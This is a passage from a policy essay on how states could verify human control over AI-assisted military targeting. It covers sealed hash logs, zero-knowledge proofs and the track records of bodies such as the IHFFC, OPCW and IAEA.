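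*Allied intelligence* belongs to another government, which usually shares it on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. If an ally's phone intercept had placed rockets in the warehouse, a reviewer might learn that a partner's report supported the strike but not what the report said. Official casualty figures can also leave out allied strikes. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, covers only casualties from US-operated weapons in its report for 2025 (Department of War, 2026). The report would therefore omit deaths caused by an ally bombing a building that American software had recommended as a target.

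Companies may refuse to show proprietary code, and governments may back them, as Türkiye's reservation on sharing source code suggests. A reviewer can often manage without the code by running the program on test cases, such as pictures of crane lorries. This only works if the supplier has kept the version in use at the time.

A language model may give a different answer when the same version is run again, as often happened in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, draws on an older technique of recording a program's random choices together with its inputs. An investigator can use these records to try to replay the original decision rather than generate a new one.

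Frequent software updates make oversight harder. Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for developing software with AI's help, took effect on 8 September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If engineers release a new version every week, a six-month campaign involves about 26 versions. A sample that showed no problems in the spring would be weak evidence about the version in use by the autumn.

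When a loitering munition loses radio contact, its last images exist only on board, and the explosion destroys them. Jamming is likely to be worst where the fighting is heaviest, so strikes there are the most likely to lack a record. A force that wants to hide a bad strike can also blame jamming for the missing images.

The outcome of a strike is often the least well recorded part, because a drone's camera can't see who was inside a building. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) examined how well the department had carried out its plan to reduce civilian harm. According to passages The Intercept (2026) quoted in May, parts of the department had stopped funding the platform for managing data on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the people who did the work. The Intercept also found that US Southern Command could not cope with the volume of casualty reports after the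 attack on Venezuela in January. If nobody records the civilian deaths from a strike, an auditor will wrongly conclude that it killed no civilians, and auditing a larger sample of strikes will not correct the error.

### Why is human control hard to verify from outside?

Inspectors have long verified arms treaties by measuring physical things. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could distinguish missile types by their neutron radiation, with little disruption to the forces they were inspecting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

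Autonomy may be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon, Kallenborn writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). Armed forces would probably refuse to let foreigners read their control software. Even if they agreed and inspectors found no autonomous mode, someone could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

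Kallenborn therefore looks for evidence after an attack. A weapon that reacts faster than any person could may have acted alone, and hundreds of drones that adapt to events together probably do not each have an operator. Investigators can also take apart a drone that has been shot down. The lack of any means of receiving commands is strong evidence that it was autonomous, while Kallenborn considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that it was not.

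These clues are useful but easy to misread. A weapon reacts just as quickly when a supervisor could have stopped it as when nobody is watching. A large formation may be following preprogrammed routes, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The technique exposes little that is new, since a drone that falls behind enemy lines is already in the enemy's hands, but other adversaries could still learn from published results how to jam it.

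Experts also disagree about how much a government could hide before a war. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they add routine inspections and national intelligence as ways to detect large programmes. Kallenborn argues that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built automatic paintball turrets at home. Gubrud and Altmann's expectation is plausible for a fleet of autonomous combat aircraft, but much less so for cheap drones, because a force can change their software after delivery. Russia and Ukraine have made more than a million of these drones.

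### How would sealed records work?

Gubrud and Altmann accepted in 2013 that nobody could prove in advance that a weapon had no autonomous mode. They proposed to verify afterwards that a person had controlled each attack:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, their commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
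2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores a *hash* of the record and the time of the command. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
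5. Later, the inspectors ask for the full record of a particular attack, calculate its hash again and compare the two.

Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. If an army rewrote its log so that a fifteen-second approval appeared to have taken fifteen minutes, the log's hash would not match the inspectors' copy. If the two hashes match, the record has not changed since that copy was made. The two times show whether the command came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon and the console were in contact.

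The scheme would not show that the operator had thought about the target, because someone who pressed the button for every target on the screen would also leave a perfect record. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted a stricter standard, under which the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Inspectors could check part of this by using the recorded screen to see whether the commander had any raw images. The standard would rule out much of what officers now do with Maven.

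A thief who broke into the inspectors' database could read the times of the records, which could show how often a unit attacked and at what hours. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The thief could also work out very short records by trying every likely entry until its hash matched. Engineers can prevent this by adding random data to each record before hashing it.

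The full records would reveal far more, including how capable the sensors are and how the crews work. Altmann suggests that inspectors wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much longer than a year. This delay would protect a unit's plans, but it may be too short to protect a camera's capabilities, which may stay secret for a decade. A state could protect information about its sensors by showing only selected parts of a record, but inspectors would then have less evidence to judge.

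Altmann would let inspectors choose which attacks to examine, either at random or in response to suspicions. Choosing at random looks safer, because states may be reluctant to accuse one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections", but no state has ever used one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The collected hashes would also give auditors much of what the rule of three requires, a numbered list that the armed force cannot rewrite. Auditors would still have to compare the list with satellite pictures and casualty reports, because an attack from an unregistered console would leave no hash.

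According to Altmann, the extra equipment would cost very little compared with the weapons. He also says nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. One way might be to let software choose the target while a camera records an operator pressing a button.

Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack must instead send their data to the control station before they strike, which works only while the radio link holds. The scheme is therefore more convincing for a remotely controlled drone than for a munition that searches for targets beyond radio range, which is the weapon a ban would most need to cover.

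An armed force could use the method without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes in the meantime. A government could likewise seal the files behind a software-generated target list and give the hashes to an inspector general. If the Pentagon had done this before February 2026, investigators could be confident that nobody had since altered the record of who dismissed the warnings about Minab.

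### What have newer methods added?

Most of the recent work concerns civilian AI, so its value for targeting still has to be inferred. *AUDITA* builds on an earlier system, PeerReview, in which every computer signs its messages and outside witnesses audit the logs. When the witnesses detect a fault, they can tie it to the computer responsible, and an honest participant can defend itself against a false accusation. In targeting, signed messages could show whether a database sent the wrong entry or the targeting program garbled a correct one, which might settle a dispute between a supplier and an armed force. But the logs would also show which military systems exchange data, and that information would be valuable to a hacker.

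A log can fail more simply, when a computer crashes before saving an entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a receipt meant to confirm that the record of a decision has been stored. The receipt would prove that the record had existed, even if someone later denied it, and would reveal little to an adversary if it contained no details of the target. It is harder to decide what to do when no receipt arrives. An officer can reasonably delay a strike on a warehouse until the system works again, but a ship's crew cannot wait while a missile approaches. According to the paper, logging can support oversight but cannot by itself satisfy a legal duty of oversight.

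*AIREP* (2026) sets out a common format for evidence about each AI decision, so that a reviewer in another organisation can check it. This could help when an American program, a European army and an allied intelligence service all contribute to one strike. But the protocol does not by itself stop an operator from showing different reviewers different versions of a log. It also leaves secure storage to other systems. If an enemy stole the underlying files, a common format might make them easier to search.

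Cryptographers are working on a more ambitious method, a *zero-knowledge proof* that can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. Keeping the weights hidden addresses the main objection to letting foreign inspectors examine a targeting model. But the inspectors might still see the input and the output, both of which could be secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2024 result in which one proof took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes) for Llama-13B, a small language model by current standards. That is slow, but the proofs aren't needed before the attack. A single processor of the kind used in that experiment could complete an audit of 300 strikes, with one output each, in under three days. Larger models would take longer, and a real target file may contain many outputs. The proof would show which model had recommended a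 building but not whether the building was a school.

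## Would states accept such a body and follow its findings?

Sealed logs and mathematical proofs help only if a government lets outsiders see them, and governments have mostly refused outside scrutiny of how they fight. In 2015 Switzerland and the ICRC proposed a new international mechanism to improve compliance with humanitarian law. States rejected it then and again in 2019, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. A body that reviewed AI targeting would probably meet more resistance, because its members would want to see software and intelligence files.

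### What would a government lose or gain?

A government that lets reviewers in may lose a military advantage. Their report could reveal that a loitering munition confuses crane lorries with launchers, or their questions could slow a campaign. The government also risks exposing intelligence, since a target file can show whose phones an army intercepts. It may also create evidence against its own officers. The investigators who examine chemical attacks in Syria, for example, must pass their findings to a UN mechanism that prepares cases for criminal courts.

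The best reason for states to accept such a body is fear of an accident that starts a war. They may also accept if the enemy has to open its files too, but this works only between forces with similar secrets to protect. An army with targeting software gains little from such a bargain with an armed group that has none. Allies who supply weapons or bases can make review a condition of their help, and voters can demand it after a disaster.

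Rivals' interests overlap most on preventing accidents, especially near nuclear forces. Both sides would suffer if an accident led to war, and a government can explain a malfunction without admitting a crime. The United States and China have already agreed on human control over nuclear decisions and on a channel for AI incidents. Rivals' interests overlap much less on civilian harm, because each gains when the other's mistakes become public. They are therefore more likely to accept a body that deals with escalation than one that investigates particular cases of civilian deaths.

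### A commission that waits for consent

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC), a body of fifteen experts established under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, is the only standing body created to investigate violations of humanitarian law. *Fact-Finding in International Law* (Braverman, 2026) recounts that when diplomats drafted the article in the 1970s, some wanted compulsory investigations and others saw those as an intolerable intrusion on sovereignty. Under the compromise they reached, a state may accept the commission's authority in advance, but only in relation to other states that have done the same, or it may decide case by case.

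By July 2024 only 76 of the 174 parties to Additional Protocol I had accepted in advance the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission's authority to investigate, according to the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024). Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, which left Britain as the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. After an American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the commission offered its services but could not investigate without the consent of the states involved, according to the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018).

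The commission has since found a way to act without the consent of the warring parties. Article 90 also lets it use its "good offices" to restore respect for the law, and it interprets this as not requiring their consent. It first did so in 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on a patrol of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE asked for a forensic investigation, which concluded that nobody had targeted the patrol (OSCE, 2017). Braverman welcomes this approach but thinks it is open to legal challenge. The commission's own rules treat good offices as a step that follows an enquiry, so a hostile state could argue that the same consent rules apply.

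The second case was much closer to AI targeting, although nobody has shown that AI played a part. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones struck a World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza and killed seven people, one of them Polish. An Israeli inquiry found that Israeli forces had mistaken an aid worker for a gunman, and the drone operators had apparently not received details of the convoy's agreed movements. Poland accepted the commission's offer of help and received a confidential report that October, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025).

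In August 2026 Israel's military closed the case without a criminal investigation. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that the military had already removed two officers and reprimanded three. Poland summoned the Israeli ambassador, and Britain, Canada and Australia called the decision "shameful". These four friendly governments, whose citizens had died, could not obtain a prosecution. The commission's report is secret, so the public cannot compare it with Israel's account.

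### Investigating without the suspect's permission

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has shown that investigators can name a culprit even when the culprit objects. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in October 2017 (UN News, 2017), and the team's mandate ran out that November.

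A French-led group of 34 countries then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency assign responsibility (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). Russia called such moves outside the Security Council "illegitimate". That November it tried to postpone the investigations and lost by 82 votes to 30 (Arms Control Today, *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*). It also opposed any budget that paid for the new team. Members passed the budget by 99 votes to 27 in 2018 and by 106 to 19 in 2019, according to Digital Journal.

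The Investigation and Identification Team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, so it relied on witnesses, satellite images, munition fragments and chemical samples. Its first report, in 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks. The agency's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that no member had ever lost those rights before.

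Reuters (2026) called the penalty "largely symbolic", and Bashar al-Assad's government continued to deny everything. Investigators got full access to the country only after Assad fled in December 2024. The team's fifth report drew on 53 witness statements, more than 15,600 files and, for the first time, Syrian cooperation (OPCW, 2026). The new government opened undeclared sites, where the agency found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and Syria regained its voting rights in July 2026 (Newsday, 2026).

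The fall of Assad changed Syria's behaviour far more than the findings had. But the 2021 decision had set out what Syria had to do to regain its rights, as the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records, so a government that wanted to cooperate knew where to start. The evidence was also still available.

### Inspectors without access in Iran

Nuclear inspectors have stronger rights than either of these bodies, because a treaty obliges Iran to admit them. But their access shrank after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law barring the inspectors, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). PBS reported that Iran later let them into each undamaged facility at least once, but not into the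 bombed ones.

The IAEA therefore cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, which it should check every month. Its inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, and the agency still does not know exactly where that plant is.

Iran gave its reasons in letters described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It cited American threats against its nuclear sites and a fear that others would misuse what inspectors learned, since Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on its programme. These may be excuses, but an army would make the same objection to reviewers of its targeting software, because a list of where it stores and runs that software would help an enemy plan an attack. In November 2026 the United States, which had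 bombed the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Penalties can also reduce inspectors' access. When Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspections in September 2025, Chatham House judged that the deal was already in trouble because of looming sanctions.

### What made findings count?

| | IHFFC | OPCW attribution team | IAEA in Iran |
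|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By consent, or from outside | Could not compel; full access after 2024 | Legal right, blocked at bombed sites |
| Funding | Accepting states; the side that requests an enquiry advances its cost | Agency budget, passed by vote | Agency budget |
| Publication | Only if all parties to the conflict ask | Public, with redactions | Confidential to member states, though reporters often see it |
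| Consequence | None set | Suspension by two-thirds vote | Board can report a breach to the Security Council |

Standing access is useful even after a state withdraws it. Earlier inspections gave the IAEA a baseline, so governments know roughly how much uranium inspectors can no longer check and how long it has gone unchecked. Nobody has a baseline for targeting software, so if an army barred reviewers now, outsiders would not know what it had stopped showing them.

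The chemical team survived because its funding needed only a majority vote. If the budget had required consensus, Russia could have blocked it and ended the investigations without disputing any findings.

The clearest difference between the Syria and aid convoy cases is publication. Other governments could cite the OPCW's report when they voted, whereas Poland holds a report that it cannot easily use in public. A state may admit more in private, and confidentiality suits a body that is trying to calm a crisis, but it does little for bereaved families.

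*Consequences set in advance* spare members from inventing a punishment while a powerful ally of the accused lobbies against it. But losing a vote at an agency would hardly trouble the United States or Russia. A consequence that allies and suppliers control might be more useful, such as an automatic pause in software updates or intelligence sharing for one type of target until the army fixes the fault. No existing body has tried this with a major power, so its effect is unknown.

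### Who should sit on it?

A panel without military experience would misjudge what an officer could have done in fifteen seconds, and armed forces would dismiss its findings. Braverman describes a similar doubt about human rights bodies, which apply humanitarian law but do not always have expertise in it. But a serving officer depends on a defence ministry for promotion, and a retired one may be advising a company that sells targeting software. A reasonable compromise would be to appoint retired officers from uninvolved countries and have them declare their business interests.

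States nominate and elect the IHFFC's experts, so governments have some trust in them, but critics can easily question their independence. For example, a Polish lawyer was the commission's first vice president while it was working on Poland's case. Nothing suggests that this affected the work, but a rule that members step aside from their own country's cases would address the concern. In a formal enquiry, Article 90 lets each side appoint one of the seven investigators, who cannot be a citizen of any country in the conflict. Each government therefore has an investigator it trusts, but neither appointee can outvote the rest.

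For its fifth report, the OPCW team included staff from all five of the agency's regional groups and took technical advice from specialists of several nationalities who had not worked on the incident before. Choosing investigators carefully does not guarantee that states will cooperate. Inter Press Service reported that Israeli officials accused a UN commission on Gaza of bias and refused to work with it.

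Members who disagree with a finding need protection too. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article very critical of the OPCW, reports that an inspector named Whelan objected in 2019 that the agency's report on an attack in Douma, Syria, left out the views of toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The agency's director-general answered in 2020 that evidence did not support the objecting inspectors' views, and the attribution team later found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. Whoever was right, the dispute gave Syria's defenders arguments they could use for years. A body could reduce that damage by letting members publish a dissent with the main report, as judges at the International Court of Justice do. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing openly recorded its disagreement over the second bomb on the railway bridge,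 which makes its report more believable.

### Which route could create it?

The CCW includes the main military powers, but the experts who received a mandate there in November 2026 must work by consensus, so Russia or the United States alone could block any clause on inspections. Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be "counterproductive", and it has good reason to prefer a forum where it has an effective veto.

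Campaigners usually cite the landmine ban as a precedent. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere, and the treaty opened for signature in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW again failed to agree on a ban, and a convention followed in 2008. The mine-clearance charity MAG says the first treaty inspired the second. Both processes were quick because the governments most likely to object stayed away, but those governments then did not join either treaty.

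The UN General Assembly can also act by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2016 it created the mechanism that preserves evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. A similar body could collect evidence about AI-assisted strikes without waiting for the Security Council, but it could not enter a country or inspect targeting logs without permission.

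A small group of willing states could start soonest. Its members could review one another's systems, agree on what to log and pay for a few investigators. The weakness is that the most careful armies would be inspecting each other. The chemical weapons case suggests how such a group can grow, since 34 countries began the campaign and 82 voted for it. That coalition is still active and publicly backed the team's latest report in March 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026). But it had an existing agency and a ban that nearly every country had accepted. Oversight of targeting software has neither, so a small group would probably have to run its own reviews for some years before a wider vote was worth holding.

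### Does a treaty work without the major powers?

The landmine treaty has changed states' behaviour considerably, even though the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Since 1999, 31 parties have finished clearing mines from their territory, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). MAG (2025) reported that parties released 1,114 square kilometres of land and destroyed 105,640 anti-personnel mines in 2024.

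Its influence on armies at war is weaker. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty. The total is a poor measure of compliance because many victims in Syria were people returning home to old explosives. The list of states using mines is a better measure. Researchers found new use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran and Ukraine, and only Ukraine belongs to the treaty.

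Only one of the five mine users belongs to the treaty, but this may overstate the treaty's effect, because countries that expected to need mines were less likely to join. The recent withdrawals help to separate the treaty's influence from this difference in who joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states kept to the ban until they came to fear a Russian invasion. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during a war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step that Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon recently joined. Governments seem to keep to it when they can give up mines with little sacrifice, but not when they think their survival may depend on them.

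A treaty on AI targeting that the major powers did not join would probably follow the same pattern. It could change what most countries buy, export and teach their officers, and a group of European buyers could insist that American suppliers keep proper logs. It would have less influence on an army that was short of soldiers and under attack.

Such a body would also have less physical evidence to work with than the campaigners who monitor the mine ban. They publish a yearly report naming the governments that lay mines, and they need nobody's consent because a mine leaves fragments and often a survivor who can show where it was. A missile crater doesn't show who or what chose the target.
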